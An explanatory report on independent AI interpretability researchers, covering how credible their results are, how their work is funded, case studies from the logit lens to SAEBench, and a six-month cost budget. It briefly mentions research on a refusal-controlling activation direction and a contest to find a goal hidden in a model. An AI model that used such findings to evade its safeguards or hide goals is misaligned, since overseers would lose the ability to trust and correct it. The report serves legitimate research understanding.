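# Independent researchers in AI interpretability: the credibility of their work and how it is funded

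## What independent means, and what would make interpretability work credible

Interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Training a large language model adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the outputs are right. No person sets these numbers by hand, so engineers can read every one without knowing what any of them means. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of the field, try to identify a network's working parts and what each one does. The branch grew from a handful of people to potentially hundreds in about five years, according to 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit, in an interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

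Many interpretability researchers work for AI companies, universities or non-profit institutes. Others do their research without an employer's support. They pay for it with savings, a second job, a grant or a stipend, and often publish on public forums or preprint servers. Whether others can rely on their results depends on who counts as independent and what would show that a result is sound.

### Who counts as independent

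John Wentworth (2021), in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, equated independence with self-employment, in which the researcher decides what to work on, how, and to what end. He excluded people who are self-employed on paper but take direction from an established researcher. Wentworth lived on grants and was writing about the theory of AI alignment, a neighbouring field, but his distinction between who pays a researcher and who directs the work also applies to interpretability.

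An unaffiliated researcher does research outside any job or degree at a university, company or institute. Some are self-supported and live on savings or other work. One commenter under Wentworth's post, for whom alignment was the fourth in a series of "long-term intense internet hobbies", found it exhausting alongside a full-time job and children. Others are grant-supported, which means a funder pays them personally for a stretch of work and nobody supervises them from week to week. Programme-supported researchers have a mentor and receive a stipend for some months from a fellowship such as MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs early-career researchers with experienced ones. Researchers with any of these kinds of support may also work in informal teams, where the mentor holds a post at a company or university but some or all of the other members do not.

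Supervision matters more here than the source of income. Andy Arditi led the paper showing that a single direction in a language model's activations governs whether it refuses a request. He was a MATS scholar at the time, and his mentor, Nanda, told 80,000 Hours that Arditi did basically all the actual work. The paper strengthens the record of independent researchers if it counts as independent research, but if it counts as the product of a mentored team, it is poor evidence of what one person can do alone on a grant. According to Nanda, a mentor suggests problems, knows the earlier literature and looks for flaws in the results before outsiders see them. A researcher working alone has to find some substitute for all of that.

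Selection also makes the comparison harder to interpret. MATS is nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a feature in the online AI publication Transformer, so its scholars would probably do better than average even without mentoring. A senior co-author doesn't guarantee that a paper is correct, either. Nanda has written that he is sure at least one paper he co-authored in the previous year or two is substantially false.

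### What interpretability researchers do

The main techniques are easiest to follow with an example Nanda used in the same interview. A language model answers "basketball" when asked what sport Michael Jordan plays and "baseball" when asked about Babe Ruth. The question is where in the network that knowledge is stored.

The model turns the question into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the lists. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. If the model has open weights, meaning anyone can download its parameters, a researcher can run it on the question and record every activation. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, and at each layer the main list for every word or piece of a word has 2,304 entries.

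Reading the lists directly rarely helps, so researchers often build a probe next. For the sports question, the researcher would record activations for the names of a few hundred athletes, label each name by sport, and fit a simple classifier (often a weighted sum) that predicts the label from the numbers. If the probe also works on athletes left out of the fitting, the information is present at that layer, but the network may never use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by nearly thirty researchers from companies, universities and non-profits, therefore treats a probe as a source of hypotheses that the researcher must confirm by intervening in the network.

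Activation patching is the standard intervention. The researcher runs the Babe Ruth question but replaces the activations in one chunk of the network with those the same chunk produced for Michael Jordan. If the answer switches from baseball to basketball, that chunk carries the fact. Anyone who has a network's weights can rerun it with one thing changed, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain.

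Repeating this across many components leads to a circuit, the subset of components and connections that carries out a particular task. The researcher picks a task and a set of prompts, treats the network as a graph, and patches nodes and connections to find the ones that matter. The researcher then repeatedly guesses what each remaining part does and tests the guess with an experiment, which takes longer. Finally, the researcher checks that the circuit on its own behaves like the whole network, that it has no unnecessary parts, and that nothing important lies outside it. Sharkey and colleagues report that simple early circuits failed the first check. A circuit can also match the network on average over a task but match it poorly on individual prompts.

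All of this goes better if each part has one meaning, and single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find cleaner parts. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a list of activations, x, as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a dictionary item, a direction in the space of possible activations, and each z is the strength of that item in x. Nearly all the z's are zero. In the standard version, training minimises the squared difference between x and its reconstruction, plus a penalty on the total size of the z's. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 dictionary items and aimed for between 80 and 320 active at a time. A person or another language model then reads the texts that activate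 an item and names it. One item might represent basketball, for example.

### Four tests of a result

Every such name, and every explanation of what a circuit does, is a hypothesis. Sharkey and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have commonly presented hypotheses as conclusions. Nanda gave 80,000 Hours an example from his own work. He began a paper, "A toy model of universality", with a guess about what a network was doing, found what looked like really good evidence for it, and learned from follow-up work that he had got some of it wrong.

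Four tests can help judge whether a result is credible. They are whether other people can reproduce it, whether it survives comparison with baselines and controls, whether it passes review by people who do not know the author, and whether other researchers build on it. These tests apply equally to a salaried scientist and to someone working at home, so they are suitable for judging whether independents do reliable work.

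**Reproduction.** In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reads the write-up of interpretability research and reruns the code behind it. They tried it on 30 pieces of work, 20 by AI agents and 10 by human researchers. More than 90 per cent had at least one reproducibility failure. The figure is high partly because a fail in any one of three runs counted as a fail, and many of the faults were minor, such as missing software packages or arrays of the wrong shape. Some were more serious. In one project by an AI agent, the rerun gave a correlation of 0.72 where the report had 0.66, and the evaluators traced the gap to a score that covered only a subset of the examples. The evaluating agent also raised 51 problems that three human checkers had missed, although they used the same checklist and could run the code. It missed 20 of the 87 problems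 that they had found.

A result can be reproducible and still mean something other than its author thinks. Nanda's example is ROME, a method for editing a fact inside a language model. Researchers used it to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect was real, and the edited model would even give train directions to Rome. Later work suggested that the edit had drowned out the old fact without removing it. If a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model would answer Rome. Rerunning the original experiment would not have exposed this problem. A reproduction can reveal more if it also changes the experiment. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) does this with an earlier study of how language models handle facts and counterfactuals. The plan was to verify the original findings, then move to a larger model, Llama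 3.1 8B, and alter the prompts.

**Baselines and controls.** A baseline is a simpler method that a new one must beat to be worth using. Korznikov and colleagues applied this idea to SAEs by training ordinary ones alongside controls in which part of the network stayed at or near its random starting values. If the usual scores measure learned meaning, the controls should do much worse. They scored 0.87 against the ordinary SAEs' 0.90 on how interpretable the dictionary items are, 0.69 against 0.72 on how well single items match known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on making targeted edits to the model. In a separate experiment, the researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, so they knew the right answer. When some features were much rarer than others, as happens in real models, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, while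 accounting for about 71 per cent of the variance in the data. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. These results don't prove that SAEs learn nothing, and one of the controls could drift some way from its random start. But the usual scores hardly separate a trained SAE from a partly random one, so a high score alone is weak support for a claim about what an SAE has learned.

Beating an older method means little if the author spent weeks tuning the new method and only an afternoon tuning the old one. The most demanding standard that Sharkey and colleagues set is a fair comparison on real tasks that the author has not hand-picked, and they note that few papers attempt it. One study that came close was a contest at Anthropic, where teams searched for a goal that the organisers had hidden in a language model, and a team with SAEs won. Nanda admires the study but calls the outcome a bit ambiguous,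 because a team without interpretability tools came second, ahead of another team that had them.

**Blind review.** In double-blind review, authors and reviewers do not know one another's identity, which makes it attractive to unknown authors. Its weakness is that reviewers mostly read the paper and rarely have time to run the code. When Bai and colleagues took away their AI agent's access to the code, or its ability to execute it, the agent's agreement with human experts fell from above 80 per cent to about 45 per cent on average. The agent is an imperfect stand-in for a conference reviewer, but a reviewer who doesn't run the code has much the same limitation. Human reviewers are also unpaid and overworked, and Transformer reports that so many now use ChatGPT to write their reviews that ICML, a major machine learning conference, has condemned the practice. Anonymity can also fail, since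 people have often seen the big papers on social media before the conference.

Much interpretability work is never submitted for peer review. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, has listed the reasons AI safety researchers outside academia give for not submitting their work for review, including that they already work with everyone they want to talk to and that they don't know how to write machine learning papers. The lack of a peer-reviewed version is therefore weak evidence against a result and a poor way to tell careful independent researchers from careless ones.

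**Uptake.** Researchers had already scaled SAEs up to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, two of the leading commercial models of their day, before Korznikov and colleagues published their controls. So a method can be widely used before it has been properly tested. The problem is worse in a small community. Transformer describes AI safety as a field with its own training, funding and publishing, in which many of the people share funders, offices and friends. It also cites academic language researchers who complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. Follow-up papers from one such circle are weaker evidence than the same number from strangers. A lack of uptake can mislead too, because good work by someone with no connections may go unread. Uptake should persuade when somebody outside the author's circle successfully applies the finding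 to a new problem.

### Why the field is open to outsiders

In a guide for newcomers that he updated in September 2025, Nanda argued that people can enter mechanistic interpretability without an institution. He said the field is unusually easy to learn alone because teaching materials are plentiful, feedback loops are short and the work needs only modest computing power. He recommends spending at most a month, or about 200 hours, on the basics, which include coding a small language model from scratch and learning to probe and patch. The researcher then spends two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, before moving on to sprints of one or two weeks. At the end of each sprint, the researcher decides whether to continue the project, and the default is to drop it. He thinks a researcher who is still exploring should aim for a new plot every few minutes. In biology or astrophysics,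 by contrast, a publishable result can take a six-year doctorate, according to Transformer. Nanda adds that good public work counts whether it comes from a prestigious PhD programme or from an unknown person.

He admits to being biased, and he has a stake in the matter because he recruits for his own MATS group and the guide invites readers to apply. His claim also covers only some research skills. Quick experiments teach a person to write and run experiments, but even he says that learning to choose good problems takes months, and he urges newcomers to make finding a mentor a priority. Working quickly makes plausible stories easier to produce and to check, but a lone researcher needs the discipline to check them. The computing required is often modest enough for one person, as in Korznikov and colleagues' study, where each SAE took about twelve hours to train on a single data-centre processor.

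Companies keep their strongest language models closed, so independent researchers can prompt them and read the answers but cannot record activations, fit probes or patch layers. They can only extrapolate their findings from open models to closed ones, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that methods developed on toy models or narrow tasks may not work in the settings that matter for safety. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they must join a company to work on state-of-the-art models. Even then, some employees report having little more access than academics do.

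## Results by unaffiliated authors and how they held up

Five pieces of interpretability work from 2020 to 2025 had at least one author who listed no university, company or institute. They range from a blog post by one pseudonymous writer to a benchmark with fifteen authors. Other researchers have since tested, corrected or extended each of them.

### Reading a prediction early

In 2020 a pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, posted *interpreting GPT* on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers publish. The post listed no affiliation or funder. It introduced the logit lens, a way to see what a language model would predict if it stopped partway through its computation.

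The author studied GPT-2, an OpenAI model whose largest version has 48 layers. A list of 1,600 numbers passes through them, and each layer changes it a little. At the end, the model multiplies the list by a matrix to get 50,257 scores (logits), one for each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary. The highest score marks the model's best guess at what comes next. The logit lens does this last step early. It takes the list from layer 12, say, and converts it to scores as if the network ended there:

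LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) · W

Here h is the list at the chosen layer, LayerNorm is a rescaling step the model already performs, and W is the model's own output matrix. The method needs no training.

The lens often gave nonsense in GPT-2's earliest layers, then words of roughly the right kind, then good predictions that the last layers refined. After the words "model with 175", the prediction at a middle layer was "million". It later changed to a comma, although the correct word was "billion". When the model had to repeat the rare word "plasma" from earlier in a passage, the right answer appeared only in the last few layers.

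The author also explained why the trick could work. Each layer of GPT-2 adds something to the list and passes on the sum, so the numbers tend to keep the same meaning from layer to layer. But a network could do the same computation if each layer rotated the list first, and the lens would then produce nonsense.

The post's first plots seemed to show the model discarding its input almost completely after one layer. Two commenters, Gurkenglas and algon33, did some of the work of reviewers by suggesting that the author measure each layer against the input as well as the output. The author did so, found a much smaller change at that layer, and added the correction to the post.

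The lens worked less well on other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) credits nostalgebraist, who invented the lens, with discovering in 2021 that it fails on GPT-Neo, a family of open models. The paper also reports that on BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top guess in more than half the layers was often just the word the model had been given. Belrose and most of the other co-authors belonged to EleutherAI, an open research group, and some also had posts at universities or at FAR AI, a non-profit.

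They also measured the lens's bias by averaging its predictions over a large amount of text and comparing them with the averages for the model's final layer. The gap was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model. For comparison, the same gap between the final predictions of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, was 0.0068 bits. Anyone who used the lens to see how the model's prediction changed from layer to layer would have been seeing this bias as well.

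Their remedy, the tuned lens, translates each layer's list into the form that the output matrix expects:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

The tuned lens multiplies a layer's output by a matrix A and adds a list of numbers b before decoding it. Each layer has its own A and b, which the researchers learn by training the lens to match the model's final predictions. The tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better on models with up to 20 billion parameters. If A leaves the layer's output unchanged and b is zero, it is identical to the original logit lens. The tuned lens therefore kept nostalgebraist's idea and removed an assumption that happened to suit GPT-2.

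By then several research groups had used the uncorrected version, some to study how models learn from examples in a prompt and others to interpret weights directly. People were still linking to *interpreting GPT* in forum posts in July 2026. A link is much weaker evidence than an experiment that relies on the method, but few blog posts in this field are still linked to after six years.

### How a small network adds

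*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied a much smaller network and explained far more of it. The paper lists Neel Nanda, Tom Lieberum and Jess Smith as independent researchers, and Lawrence Chan and Jacob Steinhardt as researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. It names no funder. Nanda thanked Anthropic's interpretability team, especially Chris Olah, for mentorship during his time there, and wrote that the investigation would never have happened without it.

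In grokking, a network memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly gets them right. The researchers produced it by training a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right, but it did not get the rest right until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times.

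Nanda worked out the algorithm from the weights. The network treats each number as a position on a clock face with 113 marks. It turns the inputs a and b into the angles wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how many times the hand goes round. It stores the sine and cosine of each angle, then combines them using identities familiar from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

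sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score, which is close to a weighted sum of cosines:

score(c) ≈ Σ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

For 100 + 50 and the answer 37, a + b − c is 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and all five cosines equal 1. The sum needs more than one value of k because with k = 14 alone, the wrong answer 45 would score 0.998, almost as much as the right one. At k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.99, so the sum is highest for 37.

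The formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. A good fit could still be a coincidence, so the researchers also deleted parts of the network's activations, a test that gave their claim more direct support than most interpretability claims have. They identified ten directions in the activations, a sine and a cosine for each of the five values of k. Deleting everything else halved the network's error on its task, while deleting only those ten directions made it do worse than random guessing.

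Knowing the algorithm also let them watch it form. They tracked how well the network performed with only the five frequencies and with those frequencies removed. By these measures, the network spent the first 1,400 passes through the data memorising. It then gradually built the clock algorithm between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while its performance on new pairs stayed flat. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the network shed what it had memorised.

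This explanation has lasted. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still treats grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely. It also describes later work by Varma and colleagues, who explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. They used that account to predict two new effects, then confirmed both. In one, "ungrokking", a network loses the general solution it had learned. Other researchers have since seen grokking in networks that are not transformers, according to *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025).

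The original claims were modest in scope. Nanda and colleagues said that the analysis took a lot of manual effort, that their measures were specific to small networks on one task, and that they could not predict when the jump would come. The measures also require first understanding the finished network, so researchers cannot use them to watch for a mechanism they have not already found.

Extending the explanation to other tasks proved harder. Nanda's universality paper was about how networks learn group operations, a family of mathematical operations that includes addition modulo 113. He later told 80,000 Hours that parts of the paper were wrong. An explanation can be right about the networks studied and still poorly describe a network that someone else trains on a similar task.

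### Cutting a network down to a circuit

Reverse engineering of this kind is slow. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) tried to automate the most repetitive part of it. The paper lists Arthur Conmy, its first author, as independent. His co-authors were at University College London, Cambridge and FAR AI. Four of the five authors, including Conmy, did part of the work at Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, which supported the project through a programme called REMIX. Three organisations donated computing time.

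Their algorithm, ACDC, searches for the connections in a network that matter for one task. They tried it on GPT-2 Small, the smallest version of GPT-2, which can complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The user supplies prompts like this one and a matching set from which the clue is missing. The algorithm treats the model as a graph of 32,000 connections and works back from the output. It patches each connection in turn with the signal from the matching prompt and checks how far the predictions move. It then removes the connection for good if

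D(G, H′) − D(G, H) < τ

G is the full model, H is what remains of the graph so far, and H′ is H without the connection being tested. D is the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of predictions differ. The user chooses the threshold τ, and a higher value leaves a smaller circuit.

On the war-dates task, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 connections, about 0.2 per cent. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the circuit included all five types of component they had described.

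A perfect match with the hand-made circuits shows only agreement with earlier researchers, who may have been wrong. Conmy and colleagues said that such circuits probably include unnecessary connections and leave out important ones.

They were equally frank about the algorithm's faults. It tends to miss components that push against the right answer, since removing them does little harm to the score. Its results also depend heavily on how the user sets it up. On two tiny models with known algorithms, ACDC did poorly when it swapped in signals from other prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced the signals with zeros. With a real language model, nobody knows in advance which choice will work.

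Others soon improved on the algorithm. ACDC has to run the model again for every connection it tests, which takes a lot of compute on large models. Attribution patching instead uses gradients, the same quantities that guide training, to estimate the effects of all the connections at once. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, cites the paper "Attribution patching outperforms automated circuit discovery" and several more recent methods. It also cites a critique arguing that the usual scores for judging a circuit are not robust, a problem that would affect many methods besides ACDC.

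ACDC's overall approach is still in use. According to *MechRL* (2026), automated methods have made the search for circuits systematic and reproducible, but each has to start from scratch for every new behaviour. *MechRL* instead trains an agent on twelve behaviours so that it can find circuits for new ones without a fresh search. Like ACDC, the agent starts from the full graph and removes connections.

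### Dictionaries of features, and how to grade them

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), one of the papers that introduced sparse autoencoders to language models, used ACDC almost immediately after its release. Cunningham, Ewart and their colleagues are harder to classify than the other authors. Three of the five listed EleutherAI as an affiliation. Of these, Hoagy Cunningham also listed MATS, and Aidan Ewart also listed the Bristol AI Safety Centre. Robert Huben listed no affiliation, and Lee Sharkey was at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

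According to the paper's acknowledgements, the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals, supported Logan Riggs. Huben had a grant from Open Philanthropy, a large funder, and Cunningham had help from the MATS programme. OpenAI gave credits for using its models, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided computing through EleutherAI. As far as the acknowledgements show, none of the first four authors had a conventional research job supporting their work on the paper.

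Their SAE computes the strengths of the dictionary items, c, from the activations, x, and then rebuilds x:

c = ReLU(Mx + b), x̂ = Mᵀc

The rows of M are the dictionary items, b is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

These are the reconstruction error and the penalty on the strengths, and α sets the penalty's weight. The researchers held every dictionary item at the same length. Otherwise the SAE could have lowered the penalty by doubling each item's length and halving its strength, without making the description any simpler.

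"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" describes sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and tests whether the features they found are interpretable. For each feature, GPT-4 read five snippets of text in which the feature was strongly active and wrote a description. GPT-3.5 then used only that description to predict the feature's activation in ten other snippets. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The first five features in one layer scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The feature that scored 0.55 responded to the letter W. GPT-4 described the one that scored −0.11 as actions performed by a subject or object, which evidently did not help GPT-3.5 predict its activation.

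On average, the items scored better than single neurons, random directions and two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). Their lead was large in the early layers, mostly gone by layer 4 and minimal in the last layer.

A second test asked the model to identify who receives something in a sentence about two people. The researchers used ACDC to rank the items by their effect, then edited them in that order. They needed fewer edits than with PCA to change the model's answer by the same amount.

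In the paper, the researchers replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. The reconstruction had lost information the model uses, so the autoencoder cannot give a complete account of what the model is doing.

The independent preprint came out in September 2023, and Anthropic published its own work on the same method in October. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites the independent work as a paper from the Twelfth International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine learning conferences, so the independent work also passed peer review.

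SAEs faced tougher comparisons in 2025. *CE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, cites a paper whose title says that "even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders". But it also cites Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, who argue that SAEs are good for steering, or changing a model's behaviour through its activations, if the user picks the right features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, notes that recent work has called the quality of SAEs into question by comparing them with supervised baselines, which learn from labelled examples of the concept the researcher is looking for.

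None of this contradicts what Cunningham and colleagues measured. Their SAE beat PCA and ICA, which also learn without labels. SAEs lost to methods that learn from labeled examples. This is a serious practical weakness, because a researcher who wants to detect deception or find a fact usually has a concept in mind and can collect examples. SAEs might still be better at finding concepts that nobody thought to label, but that is much harder to test.

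By then the field had dozens of competing SAE variants and little agreement on how to compare them. Developers mostly judged SAEs by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a small number of features. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) introduced a broader set of tests.

Adam Karvonen and Can Rager led the project. The paper lists them and two of the other thirteen authors as independent. Others came from Decode Research, University College London, Cambridge Consultants, MATS and Anthropic. Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Nanda supervised the project. The team did the work within the MATS programme with a grant from Open Philanthropy, and the cloud company Lambda gave Karvonen computing time.

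SAEBench has eight measures. One measures reconstruction, and in another a language model tries to describe each item, much as in Cunningham and colleagues' work. Two more test whether single items match known concepts. They can detect an SAE whose item for "starts with S" fires on 95 per cent of such words and skips the rest for no apparent reason. The other four test whether the SAE separates concepts. In one of these, the tester edits the SAE's items to change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, then checks that its answer about which language Parisians speak is still French.

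The team trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and ran the tests on them. Good reconstruction was a poor predictor of the other results. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow concepts at several nested levels, were slightly worse at reconstruction than the leading designs but did best on five of the eight measures at the usual levels of sparsity. Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction, but most designs became worse at separating concepts as dictionary size increased.

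Karvonen and colleagues also reported that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks. But on one measure, SAEs clearly beat a very basic method that tried to detect concepts from individual numbers in the model's activations.

The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. A year later David Chanin, one of its fifteen authors, published an audit that found serious faults in the benchmark. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, so any difference in the scores was noise. On the best test the scores typically varied by 0.2 per cent of their average. In one setting of a test called targeted probe perturbation, they varied by 23 per cent.

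Worse, scores on that test and a related one, spurious correlation removal, could fall as an SAE trained. Taken literally, they would mean an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. On artificial data, where Chanin knew the right answer, high scores on spurious correlation removal sometimes went with worse SAEs. The audit concludes that nobody should use either test to evaluate SAEs.

The other tests did better but were poor at distinguishing similar SAEs. Chanin trained four close variants three times each and found that only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished them. Four of those seven were reconstruction measures, the kind that SAEBench was meant to supplement.

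This weakens part of the case for Matryoshka SAEs, since the two discredited tests are among the five on which they did best, but the case for a broader benchmark largely holds. When Chanin compared very different SAEs, the measures ranked them in broadly the same order. One new test, which uses 113 datasets instead of the original's five, was reliable enough to be an example for the other tests.

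### Whether laboratories avoided the same mistakes

Most of these weaknesses also appear in work by people with well-paid research jobs. Cunningham and colleagues took their method for scoring descriptions of SAE items from OpenAI. Korznikov and colleagues later showed that partly random SAEs score almost as well on such measures, which was a problem for everyone who had relied on them. The plain SAE design that Karvonen and colleagues took from Anthropic did worse than other designs on five of their eight measures. An OpenAI team had already called its own test for known concepts "quite noisy", although the test used 61 datasets. Chanin measured the noise in SAEBench on an SAE from Gemma Scope, a set released by Google DeepMind.

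The pattern is similar for the older methods. University researchers used the logit lens before anyone had measured its bias, and teams with academic members produced some of the hand-made circuits that ACDC was tested against. The faults seem to arise because the field is young and researchers adopt methods before there are good tests for them, a problem that affects affiliated and independent researchers alike.

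Independents may be at a disadvantage because they lack the computing power and access to study the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues used models with 70 million and 410 million parameters, while the companies soon moved on to their leading commercial systems. A model's size can change the conclusion. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had a clear advantage in removing spurious correlations on a model with two billion parameters, but not on one with 160 million. Chanin has since discredited that test, but other results from small models may still not hold for larger ones.

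The independents made their work easy to check. All five projects released code that others could run, and nostalgebraist's first post came with a notebook. The authors themselves also reported several of the most damaging facts, including the rise in perplexity from 25 to 40 and the ways ACDC fails. This is creditable, but it does not show that independents in general are candid, because people cite these papers partly for their quality.

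### The failures that nobody sees

These five cases cannot show how often unaffiliated researchers produce reliable work, because they are well known only because they succeeded. The same five would be known whether fifty people or five thousand had tried interpretability research on their own. An unsuccessful project usually ends as abandoned code or a forum post with few readers, and nobody writes a paper to refute it, so the failure goes unrecorded. None of the five failed when tested, and the most recent is from 2025, so they are a poor sample even of the work that unaffiliated people have published.

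Most of the authors also had help. Nanda had learned from Anthropic's team before the grokking paper, and Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher, suggested its central framing. Redwood supported Conmy. Sharkey's earlier study of SAEs led to the 2023 paper, which he co-authored. Karvonen and Rager were part of a programme and had two experienced supervisors. Only the logit lens comes close to the popular picture of an outsider working alone, and even its author received useful comments.

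The projects also share people. Chan, a co-author of the grokking paper, helped Conmy and colleagues frame theirs, and Nanda commented on a draft. Steinhardt co-authored both the grokking paper and the tuned lens paper. Conmy advised Cunningham's team and later joined the SAEBench team, as did Nanda. The projects' success may be better evidence of the value of belonging to such a connected group than of an outsider's chances.

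A fair estimate of the success rate would have to start from a list of people made before anyone knew their results, such as everyone who received a grant from one fund in a given year, and include the projects that produced nothing as well as those that produced a paper like these.

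## What one person can run without an employer, and what it costs

The unaffiliated authors described above worked mostly on small models such as GPT-2. Anyone who wants to study a larger model has to pay for a computer with enough memory to hold it and fund months of their own work.

### Memory and storage

Developers usually release open models at two bytes per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs 16 GB of memory, which a high-end gaming graphics card can provide. A model with 27 billion needs 54 GB, so it has to run on a data-centre card, which commonly has 80 GB. A model with 70 billion needs 140 GB for the weights alone, so the researcher has to split it across at least two cards.

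Running a model takes more memory than its parameters alone, because the computer also has to hold activations, and many more of them if the researcher wants gradients, which several interpretability methods use. Storing each parameter in half a byte reduces the 70-billion-parameter model to 35 GB. But the compressed model computes slightly different numbers, so the researcher must check that it still behaves like the original on the task being studied.

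Saved activations take up disk space too. Gemma-2-2B produces a list of 2,304 numbers at each layer for every token (a word or piece of a word). At two bytes a number, one layer's activations for 100 million tokens come to

100,000,000 × 2,304 × 2 bytes ≈ 461 GB

Storing the activations from all 26 layers would take about 12 TB. Training an SAE can easily take that much text, so programmers usually record a small batch of activations, train on it and delete it. Probes need far less. To find out where the model stores which sport each of 500 athletes plays, a researcher could save one list of activations per name at every layer, about 60 MB in total. That project could run on a laptop, while training SAEs on the same model requires a rented graphics processor (GPU).

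### A six-month budget

Joseph Bloom, then an independent researcher, estimated in funding records from early 2024 that a GPU cost $3 an hour and that training one sparse autoencoder on GPT-2 Small took 12 hours. Training twelve autoencoders would cost about $400, which Bloom called a lower bound.

One guide to living costs is the $10,000 that Bryce Meyer requested to cover two months in 2025, according to Manifund's *TransformerLens bridge funding*. Meyer was maintaining TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability, at the time. Manifund is a website where people post funding requests and donors choose which to support.

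The third expense is API use, which means paying to send text from a program to a company's model. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave two research agents $3,000 each in API credit for six days. One agent spent a little over $1,000 and the other about $1,200.

With those prices, a six-month project that trains some SAEs might cost:

| Item | Assumption | Date of price | Cost |
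|---|---|---|---|
| Living costs | 6 months at $5,000 | 2025 | $30,000 |
| GPU for everyday experiments | 520 hours (4 a day, 5 days a week) at $3 | Early 2024 | $1,560 |
| GPU for training | 24 SAEs at 12 hours each, at $3 an hour | Early 2024 | $864 |
| API use | About the same as one six-day agent run | 2026 | $1,200 |
| Total | | | $33,624 |

Living costs make up 89 per cent of the total. The GPU price is the least certain figure, because it is more than two years old and depends on the card. Another applicant on Manifund budgeted $400 for 50 to 80 GPU hours, or $5 to $8 an hour. At $8, the total would rise to $37,664. The number of hours affects the total more than the hourly price does. Bloom had budgeted $10,000 a year for computing and thought the true figure could be two to five times that. At five times, six months of computing would cost $25,000, nearly as much as the researcher's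 living costs.

The applicant who asked for 50 to 80 GPU hours wanted only another $400 for three or four weeks of full-time work. At that rate, six months would cost about $3,000, a tenth of the figure in the table. The applicant had personally paid for more than 3,000 earlier experiments and was studying a network with only 103,000 parameters. Few people could cover rent and food on $400 a month without other support. Even $5,000 a month has to cover a self-employed person's tax and insurance.

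Grants for small projects also vary. Neel Nanda's donations on Manifund include $5,400 for interpretability research in spring 2026 and $15,000 for a project from February to June. Either project may also have had other funding.

### Tools that other people maintain

At $5,000 a month, the researcher's time costs more than all the GPU hours and API use in the budget, so free software that saves a month of programming is worth more than free computing.

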